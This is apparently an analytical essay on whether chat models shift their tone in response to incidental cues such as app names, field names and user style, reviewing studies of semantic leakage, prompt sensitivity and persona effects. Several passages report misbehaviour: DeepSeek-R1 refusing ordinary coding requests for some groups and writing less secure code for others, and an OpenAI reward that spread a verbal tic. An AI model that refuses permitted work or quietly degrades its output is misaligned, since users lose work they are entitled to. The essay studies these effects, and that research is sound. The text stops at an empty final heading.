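Some evidence suggests that OpenAI works on contextual tone. In January 2026, it changed the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant, then a current ChatGPT model, to make it better at "adapting its tone contextually". The release note describes this as a system prompt update, which suggests that the improvement came from new prompt text rather than further training. Developers who used the model through the API may never have received that text. A February update, which covered both ChatGPT and the API, made replies more measured and better suited to the conversation. Neither release note includes a measurement or mentions an app's theme.

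OpenAI measures how well its models follow the Spec. It gives an automated grader the Spec, a conversation with the model's reply, and a rubric that defines the boundary of compliance. The grader scores the reply from 1 to 7 five times, and OpenAI converts the median into a yes or no. This can catch a reply that breaks a rule. But the grader passes both a plain reply and a lightly nautical one if both comply, so even a perfect result would not show whether a theme had affected the reply.

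### What a developer's choice of words implies

Another argument for the view, independent of company documents, is that people constantly infer wishes from what a speaker chooses to mention. In the philosopher Paul Grice's standard account, listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating and that the remark is relevant, and they look for a meaning that would make it so. A visitor who hears "the baby's asleep upstairs" lowers their voice, because there would be little point in mentioning the baby otherwise.

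Inferring a desired tone from a remark is safest when the speaker meant the remark for the listener, could have left it out, and had no other reason to make it. "You are the assistant for a children's app" meets all three conditions, since the developer wrote it for the model and its only use is to affect what the model does. The argument is therefore strong for role labels, though it supports using short words much more strongly than adopting a persona that giggles.

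An app's name is weaker evidence of the tone a developer wants. Someone chose the name Black Flag Budget to attract customers, and the developer put it in the prompt so that the assistant can answer questions about the app, such as its price. Those reasons are enough to explain why the name is there. It is still evidence that someone at the company likes pirates, but they may want the theme only in the branding.

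The argument is weakest for a variable name. A programmer chose `doubloon_balance` for other programmers, not for an assistant, perhaps years before anyone thought of adding one. Renaming the variable now might also break the code. Field descriptions are different because developers often write them for the model. A comment beside the field that reads "the player's treasure, shown in the captain's log" could imply that the developer wants the assistant to match the theme, which the name alone does not.

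Software usually inserts the date automatically, so it isn't a message from anyone. An assistant that says "Merry Christmas" on 25 December is relying on general knowledge about its users, not inferring anything from a developer's choice.

The rules that deny authority to tool output also matter for field names that arrive in data. OpenAI loosened its rule slightly in October 2025 and says models may sometimes treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects.

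Such rules apply only to instructions, so they neither require nor forbid a nautical reply to a field named `doubloon_balance`. The case against a nautical reply is stronger when outsiders wrote the data, because a web page full of sailors' slang is not evidence of what the developer wants.

The assistant's own earlier messages have no authority either. If its first reply opened with "ahoy", that is not new evidence of what the developer wants. An assistant that reads the setting well should be no more nautical in its tenth reply than in its first, unless the user has joined in. Under persona selection, the same "ahoy" is evidence of a playful speaker and could make the next one more likely. A matched-prompt test that ran for many turns could help distinguish the two views.

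### What silence implies

What a developer leaves out is also evidence of what they want. A developer who wanted a pirate voice could easily have asked for one, since "Talk like a pirate" is only four words long. In an invented example, 100 developers give their apps pirate names, 30 of them want a pirate voice, and 24 of those 30 ask for it. Of the 76 who don't ask, only 6 want the voice, or about 8%. More generally, not asking for something is evidence against wanting it whenever people who want it are more likely to ask than people who don't.

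A developer's silence is weak evidence about wishes that seem too obvious to write down. Few developers, for example, would think to tell a children's assistant not to swear. The argument from conversational inference therefore supports adjustments that any reader would expect, but gives much less support to adopting a full dialect.

A sensible employee would also consider what happens if the guess is wrong. Let p be the probability that a themed reply is welcome, G the gain if it is and L the loss if it isn't. The theme is worth using only if

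p × G > (1 − p) × L

With p at 8%, the gain has to be more than eleven times the loss. That might be true of "Welcome aboard" in an opening message, which does almost no harm if the user dislikes it, but it would not be true of a themed reply to someone who can't pay the rent. An assistant that reads the setting should therefore drop the theme as the stakes rise, even though the system prompt is the same. If the model has instead inferred that a sea captain is speaking, its replies should still sound like a captain's when the news is bad, though a tactful captain might also soften his tone.

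### Whether people like a persona that suits the context

Model makers would have a good reason to train this skill if users preferred the result. *Behavior-Adaptive Conversational Agents* (Rahman and Desai, 2026) describes several relevant experiments, including one in which Desai and colleagues (2025) compared a voice assistant that kept a single persona with one that changed persona to suit the task. The second assistant was a genie for commands, the *Star Trek* computer for information, an admirer for social chat and a search engine when something went wrong. People enjoyed and liked it more, and were more inclined to adopt it. They found the two assistants about equally trustworthy and intelligent.

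Desai, Dubiel and Leiva (2024) varied the subject matter instead. For health questions, people preferred a voice assistant that presented itself as a doctor to one that presented itself as a health encyclopedia. For finance, they had little preference between a financial advisor and a calculator. Human and non-human personas seemed equally trustworthy in both fields, and the researchers warned that human ones can create unrealistic expectations and reinforce stereotypes. The finance result is the most relevant to a budgeting app, and it doesn't suggest that users would prefer a captain persona to a calculator.

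Even within healthcare, it isn't obvious which persona suits the context. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Nißen and colleagues in which health chatbots took the role of a peer instead of an expert. Some groups of users felt more affection for the peer and were more willing to use it again. A model that had learned to sound like a doctor whenever the subject was medicine would not have taken the peer role with these users.

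In another experiment, Rahman and Desai found that, in goal-oriented tasks, an assistant that expressed its personality moderately scored higher on trust, perceived intelligence and enjoyment than one that expressed it weakly or strongly. If the same is true of themes, which they did not test, users would respond better to an occasional nautical phrase than to none or to a whole reply in dialect.

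These findings support the idea that fitting the context can be worth doing. They are weaker evidence that models already do it, because researchers designed the personas of the agents in the experiments. Desai and colleagues also matched the persona to the task, whereas an app's theme is often unrelated to the task. Rahman and Desai report the direction of the effects but not their size, so the benefit may be small. They start from the premise that most conversational agents keep the same persona and style everywhere. They propose a system that would switch between personas, possibly by inserting prompts like "You are now speaking as a supportive friend". Designers would have less need for such explicit instructions if models read the setting well on their own.

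### Playful names on serious services

Robinhood is a stock-trading app and Monster is a jobs site. Companies choose such names because people remember them, and a service with a playful name may deal with debt, illness or unemployment. A customer who asks Robinhood's support desk about a large loss does not want a reply with references to Sherwood Forest. An assistant that took its tone from the name would often use the wrong tone with people who were already upset.

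A defender can answer that a skilled reader looks at more than the name. The prompt also describes an app that handles money, and the user is asking about a fee, so these facts should outweigh the pirate theme. This is reasonable, but it makes the view hard to refute, because a defender can explain a themed reply as a good reading of a playful brand and a plain reply as a good reading of a serious service.

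To test this view, researchers would have to decide in advance which tone fits each system prompt. They could ask people what tone each developer probably wants, then compare the answers with a model's replies under the same prompts. Suppose people expected pirate jokes in a treasure-hunt quiz but none in Black Flag Budget. If the model joked only in the quiz, it would be reading the setting much as people do, whereas jokes in both would probably be a response to the pirate words themselves.

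## The view that it is word association or a habit from training

Pirate jokes in both the treasure-hunt quiz and the budgeting app would suggest word association. Two other simple possible explanations are that replies vary with trivial details of a prompt, whether or not it has a theme, and that the assistant picked up a habit in training that appears in every app. The evidence comes from experiments with irrelevant words and formatting, and from an incident at OpenAI, but none of it isolates the effect of an app's name.

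### How a word leaks into a reply

Word association in language models is older than chat assistants. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes a 2020 experiment on Google's BERT, a model that fills in missing words. BERT was more likely to complete "I want to become a ..." with "pilot" when the sentence was preceded by "airplane" than when it was preceded by "table".

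Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, showed that chat models do something similar and named it semantic leakage. They first gave a model a control prompt, such as "His favorite food is". They then gave it a test prompt with an irrelevant concept added: "He likes koalas. His favorite food is". OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "eucalyptus leaves". Software then measured how close in meaning each answer was to "koalas", and each pair of answers received a score:

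- 1 if the test answer was closer to the concept than the control answer was
- 0 if the control answer was closer
- 0.5 if they were equally close

The average score, as a percentage, is the Leak-Rate. A model that ignores the concept should get about 50%.

The researchers used 109 such prompts on 13 GPT and Llama models, and every model scored well above 50%. GPT-4o scored between 70% and 85%, depending on which of three similarity measures they used. People who did not know the study's purpose also judged some of the answers. Their judgments gave the largest Llama 3 model a score of 67%, slightly below the software's 71% to 77%.

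A Leak-Rate of 77% can occur when the concept affects only 54% of the answers. Suppose the concept decides the comparison in a share f of cases and has no effect in the rest, which split evenly. The Leak-Rate is then f + (1 − f)/2, which equals 77% when f is 54%. The score also counts a faint resemblance to the concept as much as an obvious one, such as eucalyptus leaves.

Names and other incidental details in a prompt can also affect the content of a reply. When GPT-4o wrote a story about a child named Coral, it set the story in a seaside town with shells, crabs and dolphins. When asked for a recipe that would use a blue pan, it suggested blueberry pancakes. By the same reasoning, an app with a nautical name might get replies with nautical content.

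The best evidence for association comes from idioms. In one prompt given to GPT-4o, a woman "got cold feet" when it was her turn to speak, and a day later she stayed at home because she had hurt part of her body. GPT-4o chose her ankle as the injured part. The literal meaning of "feet" affected the answer even though the idiom doesn't use that meaning, which is hard to explain as an inference about anyone's character or wishes.

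Post-training seems to make leakage worse. Each of the five Llama chat models had a higher Leak-Rate than its base model on the measure the researchers used for this comparison, and four of the five differences were statistically significant. Gonen and colleagues suggest that post-training favours specific, informative answers over generic ones, and that an irrelevant word supplies something specific. If so, a chat assistant could respond more to themes than its base model does without having learned which tone suits which app.

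### Whether leakage is really an inference about a person

*Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested whether leakage could be a clumsy attempt to infer what a person is like, for example that someone who likes koalas might be eccentric enough to eat leaves. It split the prompt between two people: "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models tested, eight small open ones and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, still leaked, and four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person.

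They found a similar pattern with gender stereotypes. When a prompt mentioned that someone had walked past a stereotypically feminine place or thing, such as a cosmetics store, the models guessed that the person was female 35% of the time, compared with 14% for a neutral control. Across all the places and things tested, including masculine ones, being near one had 73% of the effect of engaging with it, for example by shopping at the store.

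So a word can affect an answer about a person without describing that person. This counts against the idea that models read the setting well, because a sensible reader would not draw conclusions about Michael from Henry's taste in animals. It is weaker evidence against persona selection, which is about who is speaking. A two-sentence text that mentions koalas and then someone's favourite food could easily come from a children's story, and a children's author might well have Michael eat leaves. Gonen and colleagues compare leaky answers to children's stories. The experiment with Henry and Michael rules out the explanation that the model is building a profile of Michael, but the model may still be inferring what sort of author is writing.

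### Newer models and longer replies

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) ran the closest experiment to a themed app. They gave recent models one of 15 words in the system prompt, such as "Your word is 'violin'", and asked for a short story. The same model then read two stories written with different words and picked the one that matched a given word. Guessing would be right half the time. Four of the five main models were right at least 97% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time.

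Most models' stories still gave clues to the hidden word when the prompt told them not to mention it or hint at it. Llama 4 identified the hidden word correctly 79% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 71%, though no story contained the word. When a stronger instruction told the models to avoid every association with the word, most noticeably steered their stories away from it. For example, in one story whose hidden word was "patience", a man hurled a plate at a wall and drove off at over ninety.

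Leakage depended heavily on the type of writing. With the instruction not to hint, short jokes showed no leakage in any of the five models. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 words. In five-paragraph essays, only Llama 4 leaked clearly. A story involves many free choices of setting, people and events, and a word in the prompt can affect each of them, while a short joke involves very few. An explanation of a £15 overdraft fee is also short, and its content is mostly fixed. If association is the cause, Black Flag Budget's theme should have little effect on such an answer, but the same name on a storytelling app could have a large effect. This may still overstate the name's influence, since "Your word is" draws attention to a word in a way that an app's name does not.

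Larger models generally leak more. Holtzman and West found no leakage in Llama models with 3 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), but 84% accuracy with 70 billion. In *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, Smilga (2025) tested four Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The smallest usually leaked least, partly because it gave the same answer whatever the prompt mentioned. The second-largest often leaked most, mainly because it repeated words from the prompt. The Leak-Rate counts repetition as leakage even when the repetition is justified, as it would be with a themed field name.

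All of these studies measure what the text is about. Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025), in *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, came closer to measuring tone. They put an irrelevant happy or sad sentence before an unfinished one, as in "I lost my keys on the way here. Her passion is", and used a classifier to check whether the answer's mood shifted the same way. On their handwritten prompts, it did in 65% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information lowered the rate in two models, raised it in two and left two unchanged. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the larger ones tended to be less affected.

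The researchers describe this as a change in how something is said, but their examples suggest it is partly a change in content. After a sentence about an angry phone call, a Llama model wrote that a painting revealed a dark secret about a woman's husband. That is a gloomier event, told in much the same voice. A debt app with a gloomy name might likewise lead an assistant to mention more things that could go wrong without sounding any sadder.

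### Changes that have nothing to do with theme

Swapping one app name for another also changes the prompt's length, its capital letters and how the model splits it into pieces, and such details can affect the model's output. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only the separators, spacing, capitalisation and numbering in prompts for 53 classification tasks. Across models and tasks, the median accuracy gap between the best and worst of ten formats was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap, with Llama 2 13B, was 76 points. A format that worked well for one model often worked badly for another.

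Later studies differ on how much of this sensitivity is real. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of it comes from rigid scoring, which marks a correct answer wrong if its wording is unexpected. On one science test, the standard deviation of Google's Gemma 2's accuracy across 12 prompt templates was 28 points with conventional scoring, but half a point when another language model judged the answers. But Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, found that GPT-4o's score on a general-knowledge test ranged from 33% to 79% depending only on which character separated the sample questions in the prompt.

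The two results may be partly compatible. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), which covers 140,000 replies from four models, finds that format affects accuracy largely by changing whether software can read the answer. Ordinary formatting choices may also matter less in recent models. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), four of five models followed instructions about equally well whether the prompt used Markdown headings and lists or plain text. The fifth, a Qwen model, did slightly better with plain text.

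All of these studies measured accuracy or how well models followed instructions. Sclar and colleagues note that their method could measure formality or length instead, but they did not try it. Format sensitivity could plausibly explain why replies under one app name are a little longer or friendlier than under another. It can't explain why replies under a pirate name would use nautical language, because formatting details such as capitalization have no connection with the sea. To account for format sensitivity, a matched-prompt test should use several plain names and several pirate names, and check that replies differ more between the two groups than within each group.

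Prompts unrelated to the task can have large effects if someone searches for them. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had a model write system prompts about rituals, personas and styles that avoided any mention of the task. They kept the prompts that raised scores and varied them over several rounds. The best ones raised the average score of a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters to 73%, compared with 60% for a standard instruction to reason step by step. Prompts with themes of being first also made models choose the first answer on a multiple-choice test more reliably than a direct order did. That looks like association, but these prompts were the best of many candidates, whereas a developer choosing an app name isn't searching for one that changes the replies.

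### OpenAI's goblins

The third explanation is that an assistant's manner comes mostly from training and is much the same in every app. The best-documented example is in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

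The rise was even bigger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option was "Nerdy". Its system prompt asked for a playful, wise mentor who enjoys the world's strangeness and punctures pretension, but the extracts OpenAI published don't mention goblins. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

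The cause was that the reward score meant to encourage the Nerdy personality also favoured creature words. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. OpenAI compared answers to the same problems with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", and the answers with those words tended to score higher in 76.2% of the datasets it audited.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as training went on, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers with and without the prompt. For example, using invented numbers, if the rate tripled from 2% to 6% with the prompt, it might also have tripled from 0.02% to 0.06% without it. The habit could therefore spread everywhere and still be concentrated in one personality.

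Reusing the model's answers probably amplified it. OpenAI describes a loop:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a particular verbal tic.
3. The model produces the tic more often.
4. Some of its answers become examples for later training.
5. The model learns the tic from those examples and produces it more readily still.

The examples used to train GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

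OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5, which had already begun training, never had a Nerdy option but mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reported that OpenAI added an instruction for Codex, its coding tool, not to mention such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

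### Why the goblins cut two ways

The case is good evidence for the habit explanation. A user who saw a goblin metaphor in a cooking app might have thought the assistant was being whimsical to suit the app, when the same metaphor was turning up in unrelated conversations. A matched-prompt test would catch this mistake, because a habit that is equally strong under Clearbook and Black Flag Budget cancels out when one rate is subtracted from the other.

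But the habit appeared much more often under the Nerdy prompt, though that prompt explicitly told the model what manner to adopt. An incidental theme might have a similar but smaller effect. OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins immediately when they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company remarked that Codex is "quite nerdy", though this may only be a joke. Programmers also have an ordinary reason to mention gremlins, which are traditionally blamed for faults in machines, and OpenAI's staff were by then looking out for them.

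OpenAI did not publish the comparison that would settle the matter, which is how often GPT-5.5 mentions creatures when it answers the same questions with a coding tool's system prompt and with a plain one. It did publish a command that starts Codex without the instruction against creatures, so outsiders could run part of the test. They would also need an older model without the habit:

effect of the setting on the habit = (coding − plain, in GPT-5.5) − (coding − plain, in the older model)

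The second bracket removes the gremlins that any model would mention when discussing faulty software.

A laboratory version of the case suggests that habits and personas are connected. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained small Qwen and Llama models to mention goblins, using a different system prompt for each model. They measured how often each model mentioned goblins under its own prompt and under others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts. The Llama model mentioned goblins in 60% of replies under that prompt and in 51% under others. When the training prompt described a playful mentor, the gap between that prompt and others was about 62 percentage points, so the habit was mostly limited to the training prompt.

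The researchers repeated this with three other habits, including flattery. Habits generally spread further when the training prompt produced internal activity closer to the model's default state. The researchers' interpretation is that training under an ordinary prompt changes the default persona, which influences the model's behaviour everywhere, while training under an unusual prompt changes only a local character. This does not fully explain OpenAI's goblins, which began under an unusual prompt and spread anyway. The reuse of answers in later training, which the experiment did not imitate, could account for the difference. If the interpretation is right, a habit found in every app isn't necessarily evidence against personas, since it may belong to the default one.

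### Telling association from a change of persona

Either word association or a change of character could produce pirate vocabulary, or even a full pirate dialect. "Ahoy" and "ye" are as closely associated with pirates as "doubloon" is, and once one of them appears in a reply, the next becomes more likely. But word association should affect only words and subjects close to the theme, whereas if a different character is speaking, traits that the theme's words don't mention should also change, and they should change together. The model trained on archaic bird names showed this broader change when it gave the wrong number of states.

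Three further hypothetical comparisons would help. In the second row of the table, the app is still called Clearbook, but its prompt mentions that the company's office is next to a pirate museum. In the third, an app for people giving up smoking is called Cold Turkey.

| Change to the prompt | Word association | Habit from training | Change of persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate name, questions about money | More pirate words | No difference | More pirate words |
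| Pirate museum next door | More pirate words | No difference | Little difference |
| Cold Turkey, questions about lunch | More poultry | No difference | Perhaps a sterner speaker, but no more poultry |
| Pirate name, questions far from the theme | Little difference | No difference | Several traits change together |

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) gives an example of linked changes in a model trained to associate an invented word with a change in its behaviour. With the word in the system prompt, the model's scores for narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness on a personality test rose from low to near the top of the scale. Agreeableness and conscientiousness fell, extraversion and neuroticism rose, and openness barely moved. Assistants have had no such training on an ordinary app name, but a researcher could give the same kind of test to an assistant under plain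 and themed names.

It would also help to check whether the changes occur in the same conversations. In the earlier budgeting example, a playful speaker is present 24% of the time and uses pirate talk in half of its replies, for an overall rate of 12%. Suppose this speaker also claims a human childhood 40% of the time when asked, and the plain speaker never does. Then 9.6% of conversations contain the claim, and the two should occur together in

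0.24 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 4.8% of conversations.

If the two traits were unrelated, they would occur together only about 1.2% of the time (0.12 × 0.096). This works only if the second trait is far from the theme. A fondness for rum would be too close, because the word "ahoy" earlier in the conversation could prompt it by association alone.

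## Whether incidental cues change replies at all

Asking which traits change together assumes that incidental cues change replies at all. Researchers have tested several kinds of cue, but they usually measured accuracy, length or a model's choices instead of tone. A cue can also change the wording of most replies without making them fit a theme better, so the direction of a change matters as well as its size.

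### Role labels and settings

The most direct comparison of how role labels affect tone is informal. For *AI Personas* (2025), Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models, sent the message "I am feeling lonely" to Mistral and Gemma models under different system prompts. With a general assistant prompt, the models offered sympathy in phrases like "I'm here to listen". With a prompt for an interview coach, the reply treated loneliness as an understandable part of the interview process. When the prompt was "you're just a coding assistant", one model still offered comfort, while the other answered that it was just a coding assistant and suggested practical resources.

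These replies differ in warmth and subject, but the label wasn't the only difference between the prompts. The interview coach's prompt also included instructions on how to behave, such as asking follow-up questions, and the word "just" suggests that a coding assistant should stick to code. Hugging Face published screenshots without counting how often each kind of reply occurred, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

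*AI Will Always Love You* (2025) describes an experiment in which companion chatbots received gendered or gender-neutral relationship labels. Overall, the labels did not make the models' answers significantly more stereotyped. In scenarios involving abuse, however, models with female labels chose fewer stereotypically female emotions than the unlabelled baseline did. Models refused some questions, which leaves gaps in the data.

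Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested 162 roles in system prompts and found that they did not improve performance on factual tasks. This doesn't rule out an effect on tone, and an article in Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine, recommends personas for shaping the tone and presentation of replies.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task but kept the assistant's title the same. They had five models compare pairs of countries on questions such as which has "better vibes" or is more democratic. They asked each question either on its own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The model could reason for several hundred words before choosing.

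The researchers compared every pair of settings for each model and trait, 300 comparisons in all. The setting significantly changed the model's choices in 37% of them, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Rewording the question had a much smaller effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive, with significant changes in 33 of its 60 comparisons, and the smallest Llama model was the least sensitive, with 15.

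All five models favoured the Global South more than usual in the video blog script, and the Global North more than usual when the question came alone. Noise is unlikely to move five models the same way, so this is good evidence that a setting can change replies in a particular direction. However, the prompt stated the task openly before and after the question, a much stronger cue than an app's name. The experiment also measured preferences, not how the replies sounded.

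### App names and organisations

No published study appears to have changed only the name of an app or assistant and measured the tone of its replies. In Berglund and colleagues' work, chatbots' names affected their manner, but only after training on descriptions of those names. Research on semantic leakage shows that a single word in a system prompt can affect a story's content. Neither result establishes how a budgeting assistant would sound if the app's name were its only pirate cue.

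An app's name may affect users even if the model never receives it. Hugging Face describes apps such as Swimming Coach AI, whose creators changed the title and description that users see without changing the underlying model. If someone finds such an app more like a coach than a plain chatbot, the reason may be that they expected a coach or wrote to it differently.

One large experiment tested details about an organisation, which are similar to app names. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, studied DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The researchers started with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant that generates code" and added phrases such as "for a financial institution" and "based in Taiwan", none of which mattered to the coding task. They combined 50 tasks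 with 121 versions of the prompt and ran each combination five times, for 30,250 prompts per model. Another language model then scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5. On 85 answers that a person had also scored, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt had no added details, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. Before some of these refusals, it planned the code in detail in its visible reasoning, then replied with a one-line apology.

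Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked out an especially bad result, because it reported a rate for the Tibetan control system but not for Tibet in general. This objection has some force. Each version of the prompt received 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers, about 20 more than the baseline rate would give. If the answers were independent, this gap would be about 2.2 standard errors. Among 120 altered prompts with no real effect, one or two would show a rise at least that big by chance.

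CrowdStrike reports statistically significant increases for several modifiers, and names Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet among the subjects that led to less secure code. A table of rates for every prompt that mentioned each subject would be more convincing than the single figure. The refusals are stronger evidence, because 45% is far too high to be chance.

CrowdStrike tentatively suggests that DeepSeek may have trained its model to follow "core socialist values", as Chinese law requires of AI services. That training might have taught the model to associate certain groups with negative traits, which then affected its code. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code for these groups. Word association is another possible explanation, since text about Tibet or the Uyghurs often concerns conflict and surveillance, though it isn't obvious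 why that would lead to weaker password storage.

The experiment shows that details about a customer can change one model's willingness to help, and probably the quality of its code. It did not measure tone. Thirteen of the added phrases named a particular organisation, such as CrowdStrike. This is about as close as any experiment comes to testing a brand name, but CrowdStrike did not publish separate results for those phrases.

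### Field and variable names

Many more studies have changed the names inside a program or a data format. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) renamed variables and functions without changing what the code did. They used neutral placeholders such as `var0` in one condition and names from an unrelated program in another. They then showed models the code with two descriptions, one of what it did and one of the program the names came from.

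With the original names, GPT-4o-mini chose the correct description 99% of the time. It did equally well with placeholders, but its accuracy fell to 76% with the borrowed names. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 93% to 52%, which is close to guessing. The borrowed names also led the models towards a specific wrong answer, as their written summaries moved towards the program the names came from, though they stayed closer to the real one.

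The effect was small in another test, where the researchers asked the model for a variable's type, such as a number or a list, and the surrounding code was enough to work it out. Changing the variable's name moved accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points, sometimes up and sometimes down. Names seem to matter most when the model has little else to go on.

The models in these experiments are old, but newer ones make related mistakes. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), a case study of Claude Opus 4.6, reports that the model kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed a program from deliberately obscured code. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) reports that misleading names lead models to make more high-confidence errors.

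Field names can also affect a model's answers when the model has to write the names itself. Developers often require replies in JSON, a text format made of named fields, so that other software can read them. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, gave models maths problems and changed the name of the field for their working. The name was either the neutral `steps` or a whole sentence telling the model to solve the problem step by step and show its reasoning. On a set of school-level problems, the longer name raised one Qwen model's accuracy from 81% to 89% but lowered a small Llama model's from 61% to 48%.

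The longer field name is an instruction in an unusual place, so it is weak evidence about `doubloon_balance`. It was also part of the model's own reply, immediately before the working it affected, whereas a field name in a system prompt is usually much further away.

Models sometimes follow a field's description even when it contradicts the system prompt. Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, asked models to sort short workplace messages into four categories with made-up labels such as "tomil". The system prompt defined the labels correctly, but the output field's description swapped the definitions. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 53% to 7%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it was mostly following the wrong definitions. GPT-5.5 without reasoning fell from 100% to 73% and Claude Opus 4.8 from 100% to 93%, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 without reasoning changed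 by 3 points or less. A developer who describes a field as "the player's treasure" may therefore influence some models much more than others.

These experiments all measured comprehension or accuracy rather than manner. In a themed app, a change in manner can be hard to tell from a misunderstanding. If an assistant tells a user that they are 42 doubloons short, it may be playing along with the theme, or it may have inferred from the field name that the money belongs to a game. The misunderstanding would be worse, because an assistant that mistakes real debt for game currency might not mention the bank's fee. Asking the assistant what currency the balance is in would help show which had happened.

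### The user's own style

A user's writing style is another cue that usually carries no instruction about manner, and researchers have measured style directly in this case. In *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025) created 17 versions of GPT-4o with different ways of speaking and had each talk to every other about what makes a good day. They dropped conversations that became repetitive, leaving 124 of 136, and checked whether the grammatical patterns in one speaker's second half had already appeared in the other speaker's first half.

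To separate matching from coincidence, they made the same check against speakers from unrelated conversations. For patterns of average frequency, the odds of a repeat were about 22% higher within a conversation than between unrelated ones. In a collection of human telephone calls, the odds were 26% higher. Nobody had told the models to adapt to each other, and their system prompts had given them different styles.

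In a second experiment, Kandra and colleagues generated over 500 conversations between one pair of these speakers and found that their grammar grew steadily more alike. This result is less conclusive, because the speakers could also become more alike without adapting to each other if both gradually lost their assigned styles and returned to GPT-4o's usual one. That explanation is unlikely for the first experiment because it included a comparison with unrelated conversations.

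In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) compared models with people in the same conversations. They took everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews, removed one person's lines and had 16 Gemma and Llama models fill them in. The models' lines matched the other speaker more closely than randomly chosen lines did on nearly every measure, including length and vocabulary, and often more closely than the original person's lines had. In 62.5% of the cases tested, for example, the model's line was significantly closer in length to the preceding line than the human's was.

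Models trained to follow instructions generally matched their partners' style less than base models did, which is some evidence against the view that post-training teaches style matching. A more careful version of that view could still be right, because the base models often matched more than people do and post-training brought them closer to human levels. The trained models still repeated names from the previous line more often than people did, though.

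These experiments had models standing in for people, but Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, studied real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages. For each type of word, Blevins calculated

matching = P(reply uses it | the user's message used it) − P(reply uses it)

In English, ChatGPT was on average 6.8 percentage points more likely than usual to use a given type of function word, such as an article or pronoun, right after the user had. Users replying to ChatGPT were 3.5 points more likely. The difference was largest for negative words like "not", at 21 points for ChatGPT and 8 for users. The users matched ChatGPT about as much as people match each other.

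ChatGPT's matching score for common nouns was 0.442, over three times that of its users. Much of this may have little to do with style, because an answer about an overdraft has to mention the overdraft. Function words are better evidence of a change in manner, though they too can depend on the subject. The conversations come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Blevins found no consistent increase in matching as a conversation went on.

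Chatbots may also fail to match a user's tone when the user is upset. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026) cites work by Bardol (2025) in which chatbots over-corrected for negatively framed prompts, so a gloomy user might get an unusually cheerful answer.

Together, these findings are the best evidence that models change their manner without being told to. They also suggest that an app's name could affect replies indirectly, by changing how customers write. A customer who opens Black Flag Budget and types "ahoy, why did ye take me gold?" gives the model a strong cue to reply in pirate dialect, even if the app's name never enters the prompt.

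### The December test

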